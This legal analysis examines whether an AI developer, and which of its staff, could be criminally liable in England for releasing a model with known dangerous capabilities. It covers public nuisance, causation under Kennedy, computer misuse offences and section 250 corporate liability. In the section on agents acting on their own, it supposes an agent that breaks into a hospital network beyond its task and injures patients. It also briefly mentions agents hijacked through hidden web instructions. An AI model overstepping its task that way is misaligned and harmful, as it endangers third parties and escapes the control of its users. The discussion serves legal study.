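It is also unclear whether the developer's own estimates are among the "circumstances known to him". Suppose the chief executive honestly believed the one-in-1,000 figure, but the data in the assessment pointed to one in 50. On the second figure, the yearly chance of an attack is about 3% and the expected deaths are 300. The Law Commission's 1970 wording referred to the degree of risk the defendant knew about, which suggests using the chief executive's figure. Under the modern wording, a prosecutor could argue that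 the data were the known circumstances and that the jury may draw its own conclusion from them. *R v G* does not resolve this. Williams says a defendant can be reckless without having assessed the size of the risk correctly, but he does not say which size the jury should weigh against the benefits.

### Other models and other companies

A developer may argue that its release added little danger because people could already use an equivalent model from a rival. Suppose each model's safeguards fail 3% of the time. If each attacker makes only one attempt, on either model, the second release adds no risk. But if each attacker tries both models once, and the safeguards fail independently, the chance of getting through at least once rises from 3% to 5.9% (1 − 0.97² ≈ 0.059), so the second release adds almost as much risk as the first.

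The argument is much stronger if somebody has already published the weights of an equally capable model, because an attacker can then get the same help with no working safeguards. Even so, a novice may find a polished commercial product easier to use than downloaded weights. The developer must also have known about the other model when it made its decision. If it had run the same evaluation on both models, it could show the jury the results rather than ask them to accept its assumption that the models were equivalent.

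The argument that a rival would soon have released a similar model anyway is less persuasive. It depends on a prediction that every company in the market could make about the others. Häggström suggests that such thinking helps explain why companies keep going, but says that explaining behaviour does not automatically excuse it. He compares the behaviour to always betraying the other player in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both end up worse off if both do so. His objection is moral, but a jury asked what an ordinary and prudent person would do might well agree.

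A developer might instead claim that it makes the world safer by taking customers from a careless competitor, but attackers have no reason to switch when ordinary customers do. If the competitor's safeguards fail 10% of the time and the developer's fail 3% of the time, 50 attackers would get through an average of five times with the competitor's model and 1.5 times with the safer one. That reduction depends on the attackers switching, and they can still use the competitor's model unless the competitor withdraws it or decides not to launch it.

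### Benefits to everyone else

The developer's best argument is often that the model does a great deal of good. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for civil claims over AI in the United States, partly because it takes more account of the benefits a risky activity brings to others than rival doctrines do. The same reasoning may apply to recklessness in England, because Williams thought that deciding whether a risk was unjustifiable was much the same as deciding whether it was unreasonable in negligence, and "perhaps entirely the same".

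Suppose the invented model gives medical advice that saves one user in a million each year, or 50 lives, compared with 15 expected deaths. Suppose also that the better safeguards will be ready in three months, whether or not the company releases the model now. Waiting would avoid about four expected deaths but fail to save about 12 lives. On these figures, delay does more harm than good, and a developer with solid evidence for them would have a serious defence.

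But most of the benefits may not depend on the dangerous capability. The model can probably explain a prescription without also helping a novice to culture a pathogen. If the company could have blocked advanced questions about pathogens and kept nearly all the medical benefit, the 50 lives would not justify letting the model answer those questions. Claims about benefits also need evidence as much as claims about risks do. If a company had measured the danger carefully but merely asserted that its model would transform medicine, the jury might not be persuaded, and it would probably give the company's profits even less weight.

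### Following and breaking a safety framework

A company that followed its own safety framework has useful evidence that it considered the danger in advance and applied a consistent rule, but it wrote that rule itself. If defendants cannot decide for themselves what is reasonable when they release a model, they cannot do so in a framework written a year earlier. Industry practice is somewhat better evidence because it reflects more than one company's opinion. But Stark's proposed definition of justification refers to social expectations about risk, and the public may expect more caution than a handful of competing developers do.

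Breaking the framework does not by itself make a release unreasonable. Suppose the company in the invented case had promised safeguards that stop 99% of attempts, but released the model with safeguards that stop 97%. At 99% the expected deaths would have been five, so the breach accounts for ten of the 15 expected deaths. A jury would want to know why the company abandoned its limit. The limit might have been arbitrary, or new evidence might have shown that the danger was smaller than the company had thought. If the only recorded reason was the launch date, the prosecution could argue that the people who understood the danger best had already decided how much of it was acceptable.

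Stark's thesis gives some support to treating a breach as evidence rather than proof. He proposes a form of negligence for people who voluntarily enter an activity governed by ethical or practical codes of conduct and then break them. On his definition, the person must also take a substantial and unjustified risk that shows insufficient concern for others. He regards this kind of negligence as less blameworthy than recklessness. It is doubtful whether a policy that a company wrote for itself, and can rewrite, is the kind of code he had in mind.

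### "Substantial" and "unjustifiable" in Australia

Under Australia's federal criminal code, prosecutors must prove that the defendant was aware of a "substantial" risk and that taking it was "unjustifiable" in the circumstances known to the defendant. The code states that whether a risk was unjustifiable is a question of fact. This makes it harder to argue, as Crosby thought possible in England, that the defendant must have shared the jury's view.

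"Substantial" has no fixed numerical meaning. According to an official guide to the code, quoted by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, the drafters seem to have chosen the word for its "irreducible indeterminacy of meaning". The guide also describes the view in the textbook *Howard's Criminal Law* that the threshold depends on how socially acceptable the conduct is, so that any risk above a "bare logical possibility" is substantial if the conduct has no redeeming social value. On that view, a 0.15% chance of an attack might be substantial for someone releasing a model built purely for making weapons, but not for the developer of a useful assistant. The assistant's benefits would then help its developer twice, by raising the threshold and by making the risk easier to justify.

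Scholars disagree about whether recklessness in English law should require a substantial risk. Stark's proposed definitions require one, while Williams objected that taking even a small known risk to others is usually unjustified. For a model that might kill thousands, Williams has the better argument. A threshold that depended on probability alone could exclude the most serious dangers before the jury had considered how many people might die.

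Crosby reports that the philosopher Antony Duff also found an earlier version of the English definition too wide, because it treated every conscious and unreasonable risk-taker as reckless. She thinks the present version has the same fault. Under it, an executive who made a close and difficult decision badly could be as guilty as one who barely cared. *R v G* does not require the decision to be grossly unreasonable, and the definition does not list what a jury should consider. A provision of the Northern Territory's criminal code gives slightly more direction. Its test is whether an ordinary person with the same foresight would have gone ahead, given "the chance of it occurring and its nature".

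Australian cases would do little to help an English judge fill the gap. The official guide that the Victorian Law Reform Commission quotes found very little case law on justified risks beyond a passing example, in the murder case *Crabbe*, of a surgeon attempting a dangerous operation as a patient's only hope. According to the guide, prosecutors seldom bring cases in which the defendant could seriously claim that the risk was justified. The developer of a widely used model could make that claim, and a court trying such a developer would have few earlier decisions to follow.

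## Which offences a release could amount to

A reckless release is a crime only if it also meets the conduct element of some offence. Unlike many American states, England has no general offence of recklessly endangering other people. It has narrower offences, most of which Parliament wrote with attackers, poisoners, vandals or hackers in mind. The nearest to a general offence is public nuisance, a common law crime that Parliament made statutory in 2022.

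### Public nuisance

Under section 78 of the Police, Crime, Sentencing and Courts Act 2022, a person commits public nuisance if their act causes serious harm to the public or a section of the public, creates a risk of such harm, or obstructs a public right, and they intend or are reckless about that consequence. Serious harm includes death, injury, disease, damage to property and serious annoyance. The maximum sentence is ten years. An accused who can prove a reasonable excuse has a defence.

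These words fit a general release quite well. Releasing a model is an act, and a model that helps novices with a biological weapon endangers the public at large. Nobody needs to have suffered harm, so in the invented case a prosecutor could charge the chief executive the day after the release.

The prosecution would have to prove that the release actually created a risk, whatever the chief executive believed. If later research showed that the proxy task was misleading and the model was no help with a real weapon, the release would not have created that risk. Section 78 does not specify how large the risk must be. In the worked example, the 0.15% yearly chance of an attack would probably be enough if the jury accepted the figure.

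Many kinds of misuse may fall outside public nuisance because they hurt people one at a time. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), the House of Lords held that a man who had posted hundreds of racist packages to different people was not guilty of the common law offence, because he had injured a series of individuals and not the community. If the courts read section 78 in the same way, it would cover the release of a model that could help someone spread a pathogen in a railway station, but might not cover the release of one that helped a thousand fraudsters each steal from a different pensioner.

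A prosecutor might try to avoid the argument about recklessness by alleging intention. Section 78 also applies to a person who intends one of the listed consequences, and creating a risk is one of them. A developer that has found that 3% of attempts get past its safeguards knows that its release is virtually certain to create some risk, so on a literal reading a jury could find that it intended to create one. The prosecution would then not have to prove that taking the risk was unreasonable, and the developer would have to prove a reasonable excuse, probably with evidence of the model's benefits. A court might well reject this reading, because car makers and brewers also know that their products create some risk to the public.

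If the prosecution relied on recklessness, the defence of reasonable excuse would be of little help to the developer, because a jury that was sure it was unreasonable for the developer to take the risk would be unlikely to find that the developer had a reasonable excuse.

Prosecutors have used section 78 heavily against protesters. Doughty Street Chambers' *The use of the new statutory public nuisance offence* cites a press report of at least 201 charges against protesters by the end of 2022, in the offence's first six months. The Supreme Court has since narrowed the obstruction part of the offence. According to Solicitors Journal's *R v McCafferty*, the court ordered the acquittal of six protesters who had chained or glued themselves down outside a dairy works, because permission to enter private land is not a public right. The part about serious harm was not in dispute.

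The wording does not limit the offence to protest or to individuals, and the common law version was applied to businesses. In *R v Medley* (1834) a jury convicted directors of a gas company whose works had polluted the Thames. That waste killed fish without anyone else having to act, whereas a model with a dangerous capability usually does harm only when a user decides to misuse it.

### Injury, poison and damage

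If someone has used the model to hurt people, a prosecutor might charge older, more familiar offences. Recklessness is enough for section 20 of the Offences against the Person Act 1861, the wounding offence in *Savage*, and for section 23, the poisoning offence in *Cunningham*. Section 23 also applies if the defendant administers the noxious thing personally, or if the substance causes grievous bodily harm without endangering life.

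Aggravated criminal damage, under section 1(2) of the Criminal Damage Act 1971, carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. Caldwell committed this offence when he set fire to the hotel. The defendant must damage property, intending or being reckless about both the damage and the danger to someone's life, but nobody's life need actually be in danger. In *R v Steer*, where a man fired a rifle at a house, the House of Lords held that the danger must come from the damaged property and not from the bullets. Under the Act, altering a computer's contents counts as damaging the computer only if it impairs the computer's physical condition. A cyberattack that wiped a hospital's records would therefore not normally qualify, but one that made a boiler explode could.

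All of these offences require something to have happened to a person or to property. If an attacker uses a model to poison a reservoir, the attacker plainly causes the poisoning, but the prosecution would have to show that the developer also caused it.

### The user's free choice

The main obstacle is *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin and gave it to another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction. Asked when a person who supplies a drug is guilty of manslaughter if the user freely takes it and dies, the House answered, "In the case of a fully informed and responsible adult, never." Lord Bingham reasoned that the criminal law generally treats informed adults of sound mind as able to decide for themselves, so if someone makes a voluntary and informed decision to act, nobody else has caused that act. The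 Court of Appeal quoted his reasoning at length in *Benjamin Luke Field v R* (2026).

Lord Bingham borrowed Glanville Williams's illustration that urging someone to do something may make them much more likely to do it, but does not cause them to do it in the way that putting a kettle on the stove causes the water to boil. He also quoted the legal philosophers Hart and Honoré, who wrote that a second person's free, deliberate and informed act normally relieves the first of criminal responsibility, even if the second person "intends to exploit the situation created by the first". This fairly describes most misuse of AI models. For example, an attacker who uses a model to help poison someone knows what the model is for and what the poison will do, and decides to use both.

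Cunningham had no such argument, because nobody else made any decision between his act and the harm to Mrs Wade.

The *Field* case tested how far the principle extends. Benjamin Field pretended to love a retired teacher, Peter Farquhar, and persuaded him to change his will. In October 2015 Farquhar died after drinking strong whisky and taking a prescribed sedative. The jury convicted Field of murder after the judge told them that giving Farquhar the whisky could be a cause of death if Farquhar did not know that Field wanted it to kill him. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2021, comparing Farquhar to a weak swimmer who enters the water because a false friend has promised to rescue him. In April 2026 a different panel of the Court of Appeal disagreed, because there was no evidence that Farquhar had relied on Field to keep him safe, and he knew that he was drinking whisky.

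The Supreme Court unanimously agreed that the jury had been given the wrong test and held that *Kennedy* remains good law. Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case* reports the court's conclusion that a supplier's secret wish for someone to die does not by itself mean that the person's decision to drink was uninformed. If even a hidden plan to kill does not change who caused the death, a developer's hidden test results are unlikely to. A company that concealed an alarming evaluation would have behaved badly, but the attacker would still have known what he was doing.

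The principle does not protect a developer whose users are deceived or mistaken. Suppose someone asks a model how to clean a bath, follows its advice to mix two products, and breathes in the poisonous gas. That person did not make an informed decision to take a noxious thing. If the developer had seen the model give this sort of advice in testing and unreasonably released it anyway, section 23 might apply. Lord Bingham also made exceptions for the young, the vulnerable and people acting under duress, so a developer could not rely on *Kennedy* in the same way if the user were a child.

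The Supreme Court said in *R v Hughes* (2013) that Parliament may apply different rules of causation in different situations. The best-known example is the *Empress Car* case of 1998, in which a stranger opened the tap on a company's diesel tank and the fuel ran into a river. The House of Lords upheld the company's conviction for causing the pollution. It was interpreting a water pollution statute, and in *Kennedy* the House refused to treat the decision as a general rule. Parliament could write an offence that made developers liable for misuse in the same way, but sections 20 and 23 do not create offences of that kind.

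### Creating a risk that someone else exploits

*Kennedy* matters less for an endangerment offence, which a person commits by creating a risk of harm, even if no harm follows. Under section 78 the prosecution can rely on the risk that existed when the model went on sale, before any attacker had decided to act. Most people would say that someone who left loaded rifles on park benches had created a risk to the public, even though every shooting would be another adult's free choice.

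A developer's barrister could reply that "creates" is a causal word too, and that it seems odd to punish a developer for the risk of an attack if the developer is not legally responsible for the attack itself. The prosecution probably has the better argument, because *Kennedy* concerns responsibility for an act that somebody else has chosen to do, whereas under section 78 the risk itself is enough. But a court could use the word "creates" to keep ordinary manufacturers out of the offence.

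Even after a fatal attack, then, a prosecutor might do better to charge the developer with creating the risk than with causing the deaths. The timing of the alleged act would also matter. A company that runs a model on its own servers acts every time it answers a user, so it could commit the offence by carrying on after it learns of the danger. But a company that has published the weights may not act again after publication, and section 78 covers a failure to act only where the law already requires the person to act. The prosecution would have to find such a duty, perhaps by analogy with the burning mattress in Miller.

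### Helping a user commit a crime

Critics of the first *Field* decision, including the criminal lawyer Andrew Simester, argued that courts should not stretch causation to cover people who help or encourage someone else's act. As the Court of Appeal summarised the argument, any responsibility those people bear should come from the law on accomplices. Field could not be an accomplice, because Farquhar had committed no crime. But an attacker who uses a model to poison people has committed a crime, so the developer could in principle be an accomplice.

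Recklessness is not enough to make a developer an accessory to a user's crime. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court held that an accessory must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and that foreseeing someone might commit it is only evidence of that intention. The court accepted that an accessory need not want the crime to happen, and gave the example of an arms supplier who does not know what a customer will do with the weapons. A developer that sold a hacking model to a known criminal gang might be in the supplier's position, but one that sold an assistant to the public and spent money on stopping misuse would not be.

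The Serious Crime Act 2007 creates three further offences, which can be committed even if the user never commits the crime. Section 44 requires an intention to encourage or assist an offence, and foresight alone does not prove that intention. Section 45 requires a belief that the offence will be committed and that the defendant's act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 covers someone who believes that at least one of several offences will be committed but does not know which. Recklessness plays a minor role in these offences, for instance on whether the user would have the state of mind required for the crime. It cannot replace the belief, required by sections 45 and 46, that a crime will be committed.

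Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for a computer misuse offence. The maximum sentence is two years. An article includes any program or data in electronic form, so published weights would qualify. It is less clear whether a company "supplies" a model that stays on its own servers and only answers questions. An executive who thought such use possible but unlikely would be reckless at most, which is not enough for this offence.

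For a popular model, however, the necessary belief may be easier to prove than it sounds. If one user in 100,000 tries to use a model for hacking, a model with 50 million users will have about 500 would-be hackers, and a company that regularly closes hackers' accounts knows that there will be more. Section 3A does not specify whether the article is the model as a whole or each user's copy. This matters because the company believes that somebody will use the model for crime, but not that any particular copy will be used that way. A literal reading of section 46 raises much the same problem, and would also catch telephone companies. The Serious Crime Act gives defendants a defence if they can prove that they acted reasonably, but a court might prefer to require a belief about something more specific than crime in general.

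### Computer misuse

Two other sections of the 1990 Act do mention recklessness, though both require the defendant to know that the act is unauthorised. Section 3 applies to a person who does an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, intending to impair the working of a computer or being reckless about doing so. The maximum sentence is ten years. Section 3ZA applies to an unauthorised act that causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security, and recklessness about the damage is enough. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the serious damage caused or risked is to national security or involves death, illness or injury.

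Section 3ZA of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 is hard to apply to the release of a model because it requires an unauthorised act, and releasing a model is not one. An act done to a computer is unauthorised only if the person doing it is not entitled to control the computer and has no permission from anybody who is. A developer running a model on its own servers needs nobody else's permission. The section would otherwise suit a prosecutor, because it covers the risk of damage as well as damage itself, and the act need not be the only or main cause.

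A user who breaks into a power station's network commits an unauthorised act. Under both sections, "doing an act" includes "causing an act to be done", so the developer would also have done that act if it had caused the user to do it. But on the reasoning in *Kennedy*, the developer has not caused what the user freely decided to do. The rule that the act need not be the main cause does not change this, because it concerns the link between an unauthorised act and the damage, and the developer has not done an unauthorised act.

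Section 3 used to also cover acts that enabled somebody to impair a computer. The Serious Crime Act removed those words for England, Wales and Northern Ireland in 2008, when Parliament was replacing scattered rules about assistance with the Act's general offences in sections 44 to 46. Even under the old wording, the developer would have committed the offence only if it had done something unauthorised.

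### Misuse and autonomy in civil law

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on who is liable when AI causes harm. The statement is not binding and does not cover criminal law. *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers only civil liability for harm that nobody set out to cause.

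The Taskforce's conclusion on misuse resembles *Kennedy*. According to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026), the Taskforce compares the developer to a knife manufacturer, who presumably knows that criminals may misuse knives but is not generally liable when they do. It makes exceptions where the AI was "obviously dangerous" and lacked suitable safeguards, or where the developer could and should have prevented the misuse. It adds that the more general-purpose the AI, "the more extreme the circumstances would have to be" (quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*).

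A developer that released a model after finding a dangerous capability might fall within these exceptions. The law firm Whittaker reports in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that developers of general-purpose models are usually unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses. A use that the developer has tested and found dangerous does not fit either description. A&O Shearman, another law firm, notes that a person who created the "source of danger" that allowed someone else's misuse may be liable for it. By analogy, this gives some support to the view that a release can create a risk even though somebody else must exploit it.

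The exceptions do not carry over to sections 20 and 23. *Kennedy* has no exception for obviously dangerous products, even though the case involved heroin. Civil claimants also have less to prove, because they can rely on negligence and need only show that their claim is more likely than not to be true. A developer could therefore owe damages to the victims of an attack without having committed any crime against them.

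### Agents acting on their own

The legal position changes when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, causes harm that no human chose. Suppose a user asks an agent only to compile a report on waiting times. The agent breaks into a hospital's network to get the data. In doing so, it crashes the system that controls patients' drips, and several patients are seriously hurt.

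*Kennedy* depends on respect for the decisions of informed adults, and an AI agent is not an informed adult. The law firm Mishcon de Reya, writing about a draft of the Taskforce's statement, thought it a novel question whether an AI's autonomous actions could break the chain of causation. The final version concluded that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable in civil law for harm an AI causes autonomously, unless such acts were unforeseeable. A criminal court would probably also regard the agent as more like Cunningham's gas than like the man who injected himself in *Kennedy*; otherwise, the makers of the most autonomous systems would have the best defence.

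If the developer knew from testing that the agent sometimes broke into other systems, and realised that a break-in might injure someone, offences under section 20 and section 78 both become real possibilities. The developer could also no longer argue that the risk depended on a user's crime.

The computer misuse offences are difficult to establish even here. The developer may have caused an unauthorised act, but it must also have known that the act was unauthorised, and perhaps nobody at the company knew about the break-in until the hospital reported it. Suppose the agent had broken into other systems in four of 1,000 test runs. At that rate, the developer should expect about 4,000 break-ins over a million real tasks, so an executive who understood the results knew that break-ins would happen, though not where. Under section 3, a person's intention or recklessness need not relate to any particular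 computer. The section has no such provision for knowledge, so a defendant could argue that a general expectation of break-ins is not enough.

A case involving an agent falls outside this category if the user told the agent to attack the hospital, or if a criminal hijacked the agent with instructions hidden on a web page. In both situations a human made a free and deliberate choice, so *Kennedy* is relevant again.

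### Decisions made abroad

Many releases that affect people in England are decided in California or elsewhere abroad. The *Computer Misuse Act 1990* has detailed rules for conduct abroad. Section 3 can apply wherever the defendant was if the unauthorised act affected a computer in England or Wales. Section 3ZA also extends to acts that caused serious damage there or created a significant risk of it.

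Section 3A applies less widely to conduct abroad. The only link the Act specifies for a defendant abroad is that they were a UK national and that their act was also an offence where they did it. Under the Act, only individuals count as UK nationals. An American company or executive would therefore be outside the offence unless the prosecution could show that the supply itself took place in England, for example because customers there downloaded the model.

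Section 78 has no such provision, and without one English courts generally ask whether a substantial part of the crime took place in England. A prosecutor would argue that the company offered its model to users in England and endangered the public there, while the company would argue that its only relevant act was a decision in San Francisco. The prosecutor's argument is fairly strong if the company sells subscriptions in England and its model answers questions from people there every day. It is weaker if the company put the weights on an American website and somebody in a third country downloaded them. For section 20, an injury in England would itself be a strong link to the jurisdiction.

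A company with staff in London would be much easier to prosecute than one without, although prosecutors would still have to show whose awareness counts as the company's.

| Offence | Conduct | Fault | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public nuisance, section 78 | Creating a risk of serious harm to the public, or causing it | Intention or recklessness | Whether a release "creates" a risk that depends on a user's crime |
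| Section 20, 1861 Act | Wounding or inflicting grievous bodily harm | Foresight of some physical harm | The attacker's free choice |
| Section 23, 1861 Act | Administering a noxious thing or causing someone to take it, endangering life or inflicting grievous bodily harm | Intention or recklessness | The attacker's free choice |
| Aggravated criminal damage | Damaging property | Intention or recklessness about the damage and about danger to life | The attacker's free choice; altered data is not normally damage |
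| Computer misuse, section 3 | An unauthorised act in relation to a computer | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised; intention or recklessness about impairing a computer | A release is not an unauthorised act |
| Computer misuse, section 3ZA | An unauthorised act causing serious damage or a significant risk of it | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised; intention or recklessness about the damage | A release is not an unauthorised act |
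| Computer misuse, section 3A | Supplying an article | Intention that it be used for computer misuse, or belief that this is likely | Recklessness is not enough |
| Serious Crime Act, sections 44 to 46 | An act capable of encouraging or assisting an offence | Intention to help, or belief that an offence will be committed with the defendant's help | Recklessness is not enough |
| Being an accessory | Assisting or encouraging a crime that someone commits | Intention to assist or encourage | Recklessness is not enough |

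## Whose awareness counts as the company's

A company has no mind of its own, so a court deciding whether it was aware of a risk must look for that awareness in a person. In *Tesco Supermarkets Ltd. v. Nattrass* (1971), a House of Lords case, Lord Reid said that a company "must act through living persons", and that when the right person acts for it, "his mind is the mind of the company". For decades the courts defined the right person so narrowly that large companies were very hard to convict. Parliament passed a much wider rule in April 2026, and it took effect that June.

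### The directing mind

In September 1969 a Tesco shop in Northwich advertised a shilling off washing powder in its window. When the discounted packets ran out, an assistant refilled the shelf with full-price ones without telling the manager, Mr Clement, who wrote "All special offers O.K." in his book without checking. A pensioner had to pay the full price and complained. Tesco had a defence if the fault lay with "another person" and the company had taken all reasonable precautions, so the Lords had to decide whether Clement counted as the company or as another person.

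They held that he did not. Lord Reid thought that normally only the board, the managing director and perhaps other superior officers act as the company, while their subordinates carry out orders, even if they have some discretion. A board can delegate part of its management to someone with full discretion to act independently, but Tesco's had not done so. Clement answered to a branch inspector, with two more layers between the inspector and the board. Lawyers call the few people who qualify the company's "directing mind and will", and the rule the identification principle.

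The Court of Appeal's decision in *St Regis Paper Company Ltd v R* (2011) is a closer parallel for an AI developer. Mr Steer, the technical manager at the smallest of the company's five paper mills, falsified daily records of the solids that the mill discharged into a river. A jury convicted both him and the company of intentionally making false entries. The court held that his intention was not the company's, because he reported to an operations manager, who reported to the mill's managing director, who reported to divisional managers. A head of safety who reports to a research director would be in much the same position.

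The old rule could exclude even the most senior executives. Fieldfisher's *Reform of the law on corporate criminal liability* describes a High Court ruling that the chief executive and chief financial officer of Barclays were not its directing mind, because they lacked authority to bind the bank on the matter in question. On that reasoning, a chief executive who needed the board's consent to release a model might not have counted as the company when releasing it.

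### The Herald of Free Enterprise

On the night of 6 March 1987, the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left Zeebrugge, Belgium, with its bow doors open. It flooded and capsized within minutes, killing more than 190 people. A public inquiry found that the company was infected from top to bottom with "the disease of sloppiness". Prosecutors charged P&O European Ferries and seven individuals, from an assistant bosun to directors, with manslaughter.

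In *R v P&O European Ferries*, reported in 1991, Mr Justice Turner ruled that a company could in principle commit manslaughter. But the trial collapsed in October 1990. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Manslaughter Trial in '87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses* that the judge told the jury there was not enough evidence to convict the company or five of the seven individual defendants, and prosecutors dropped the charges against the other two. The company could be guilty only if somebody senior enough to embody it was guilty, and the evidence did not establish that any such person was. The judge also refused to let the prosecution combine several people's lesser failings.

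The case failed even though the court applied a wider test of fault than today's. Like *Caldwell*'s, the test also covered people who had given no thought to an obvious risk, but ships' masters who had worked for the company testified that the danger had never occurred to them. Somebody at a developer that has run capability evaluations has probably thought of the danger, and a dated document may prove it. The prosecution's problem is more likely to be that this person did not decide on the release.

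The Court of Appeal confirmed the rule after a high-speed train hit a freight train at Southall in 1997, killing seven people. The high-speed train's automatic warning and protection systems were both switched off. In *Attorney General's Reference No 2 of 1999* (2000), the court held that the train company could not be guilty of gross negligence manslaughter unless an identified individual was. It applied the rule to the conduct element as well as to the state of mind, and rejected "the suggestion that aggregation has any proper role to play". Parliament has since created a separate offence of corporate manslaughter that does not depend on finding one guilty individual, but the identification principle continued to govern most crimes of recklessness.

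### Section 250

Under section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, a company commits any offence that one of its senior managers commits while "acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority". This replaced the same rule in a 2023 Act, which covered only a list of economic crimes such as fraud. Slaughter and May's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) describes section 250 as a "wholesale change" that passed through Parliament quietly and without amendment.

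The Act defines a senior manager as an individual who "plays a significant role" either in deciding how to run all or a "substantial part" of what the organisation does, or in actually running it. According to Osborne Clarke's *UK Crime and Policing Act 2026 widens corporate criminal liability* (2026), whether someone qualifies depends on their actual influence over decisions, regardless of their job title or place in the hierarchy.

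The manager need not have had permission to commit a crime. The government's Explanatory Notes, quoted in Anthony Collins' *Liability for the acts of senior managers changes*, indicate that it is enough if the act was "of a type" the manager was authorised to do. Travers Smith, another law firm, adds that an act someone in that position would ordinarily do is also enough, though the precise boundaries are untested. A product head who launches a model without the sign-off that company rules require might therefore still make the company liable, because launching models is an ordinary part of the job.

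A company cannot defend itself by showing that it had reasonable procedures to prevent the offence. Jenner & Block's *Expansion of Corporate Criminal Liability Under the Crime and Policing Act 2026* contrasts this with the "failure to prevent" offences, under which good procedures are a complete defence. For recklessness, the difference is smaller than it sounds, because a jury may decide that the release was reasonable if the product head followed a careful safety framework. In that case, neither the product head nor the company has committed an offence. The lack of a procedures defence matters most when a company had a good framework and a senior manager ignored it.

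Section 250 also applies to companies incorporated abroad, and McDermott's *The UK Crime & Policing Act 2026* (2026) points out that it can cover the conduct of senior managers wherever they are based. But a company is not liable under the section if all the conduct took place outside the UK and the company would not have committed the offence if it had acted that way itself.

Suppose the product head of an American company is a British citizen who commits the offence in section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act by supplying a hacking model from California. The company cannot be a UK national under the Act, so if no part of the offence happened in the UK, it is not liable through the product head. But if a senior manager abroad committed the section 3 offence against a computer in England, the limit would not protect the company, because the defendant's nationality would not matter.

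The section does not apply to offences completed before 29 June 2026. If a developer published a model's weights in May 2026, prosecutors would have to find a directing mind under *Tesco*, unless the charge was one of the listed economic crimes. If the developer instead launched the model on its own servers in May, prosecutors could rely on a senior manager's decision in July to keep it running.

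### The developer's staff

| Person | Under *Tesco* | Under section 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator who ran the test | Not the company | Almost certainly not a senior manager |
| Head of safety | Probably not the company, if answerable to somebody below the board | Probably a senior manager, depending on the role |
| Member of a safety committee | The company only if the board gave the committee full power over releases | Probably a senior manager if the committee decides; doubtful if it only advises |
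| Product head | Probably not the company | Probably a senior manager |
| Chief executive | Usually the company, unless the board kept the decision for itself | A senior manager |

The head of safety is the hardest of these to classify. According to Travers Smith, whether a division is a "substantial" part of a complex organisation is a judgement on the facts. If every model must pass through the safety team before release, its head may play a significant role in deciding how the company runs its main business, even though a team of 40 in a company of 4,000 does not sound substantial.

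An evaluator would be unlikely to qualify, even if their report influenced the release more than anything else in the file. The definition concerns the management of the company's activities, and supplying evidence for a decision is not the same as helping to manage them. A senior evaluator might qualify if the company had in practice let them decide which models were ready.

When a committee decides whether to release a model, each member's part in the decision has to be considered separately. Suppose seven members vote and only one has read the test results. If that member votes in favour and the motion passes by four to three, the vote was necessary for the release, and the person who cast it was aware of the danger. If the vote is seven to nothing, the motion would have passed without the informed member's support, so the defence could argue that this member did not cause the release.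 A prosecutor would reply that the same argument applies to all seven members, which would mean that none of them caused it. An informed member who voted against the release has not committed the offence by voting.

### Three versions of the invented case

Section 250 changes who can make a company guilty, but one senior manager must still have committed the whole offence, including both the conduct element and the fault element. In the invented case, with its 97% safeguards and its warning that serious misuse "cannot be ruled out", the outcome can depend on what information reached the person who approved the release, assuming in every version that the release is the kind of act that public nuisance covers and that it was unreasonable on the full facts.

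In the first version, the chief executive reads the head of safety's memo, takes it seriously and approves the release. The chief executive was aware of the risk and created it. The company is guilty under section 250, and would probably have been guilty under *Tesco* too if the board had left such decisions to the chief executive. Under the section, prosecutors don't have to secure the chief executive's conviction first, or even bring a charge, but they must prove that the chief executive committed the offence. Proving that somebody read and understood a document can be difficult.

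In the second version, the chief executive sees only a summary with the words "residual risk: acceptable". This is some evidence of awareness, because calling a residual risk acceptable implies that some risk remains. But a jury must judge reasonableness on the circumstances the chief executive knew, and relying on a competent expert's opinion is usually reasonable, so the chief executive would probably be innocent.

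The prosecution could then turn to the head of safety, who knew the figures and wrote the summary. English law has long treated someone who commits a crime through an unwitting person as having committed it personally. The chief executive's decision was also not "fully informed", so the reasoning in *Kennedy* would give the head of safety less protection. If the head of safety is a senior manager and deliberately hid the danger to get the model released, the company could be guilty through them. The argument is weaker if the summary was merely too short and the full memo was attached. No court has applied this argument to a software release.

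In the third version, the head of safety knows of the danger and advises against release but has no power to stop it. The advice never reaches the chief executive, who approves the release believing the model is harmless. Both are senior managers, but neither releases the model while aware of the danger, so neither commits the offence. The company therefore does not commit it through either of them.

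The result could change if the head of safety had a power of veto and chose not to use it. But a line in a job description might not create the legal duty to act that public nuisance requires for an omission. The prosecution's case would be simpler if the head of safety had signed the order to release the model, because signing is an act.

### Knowledge in pieces

Suppose that in a larger company, three senior managers each know only part of what the memo contained. The head of evaluations knows that the model more than tripled novices' success on the biological task, but believes the filters stop every dangerous request. The head of safeguards knows that 3% of attempts get past the filters, but believes the model has no dangerous capabilities. The product head knows that anyone can sign up, but has heard about neither result. Together they know enough to recognise the danger, but none of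 them is aware of it.

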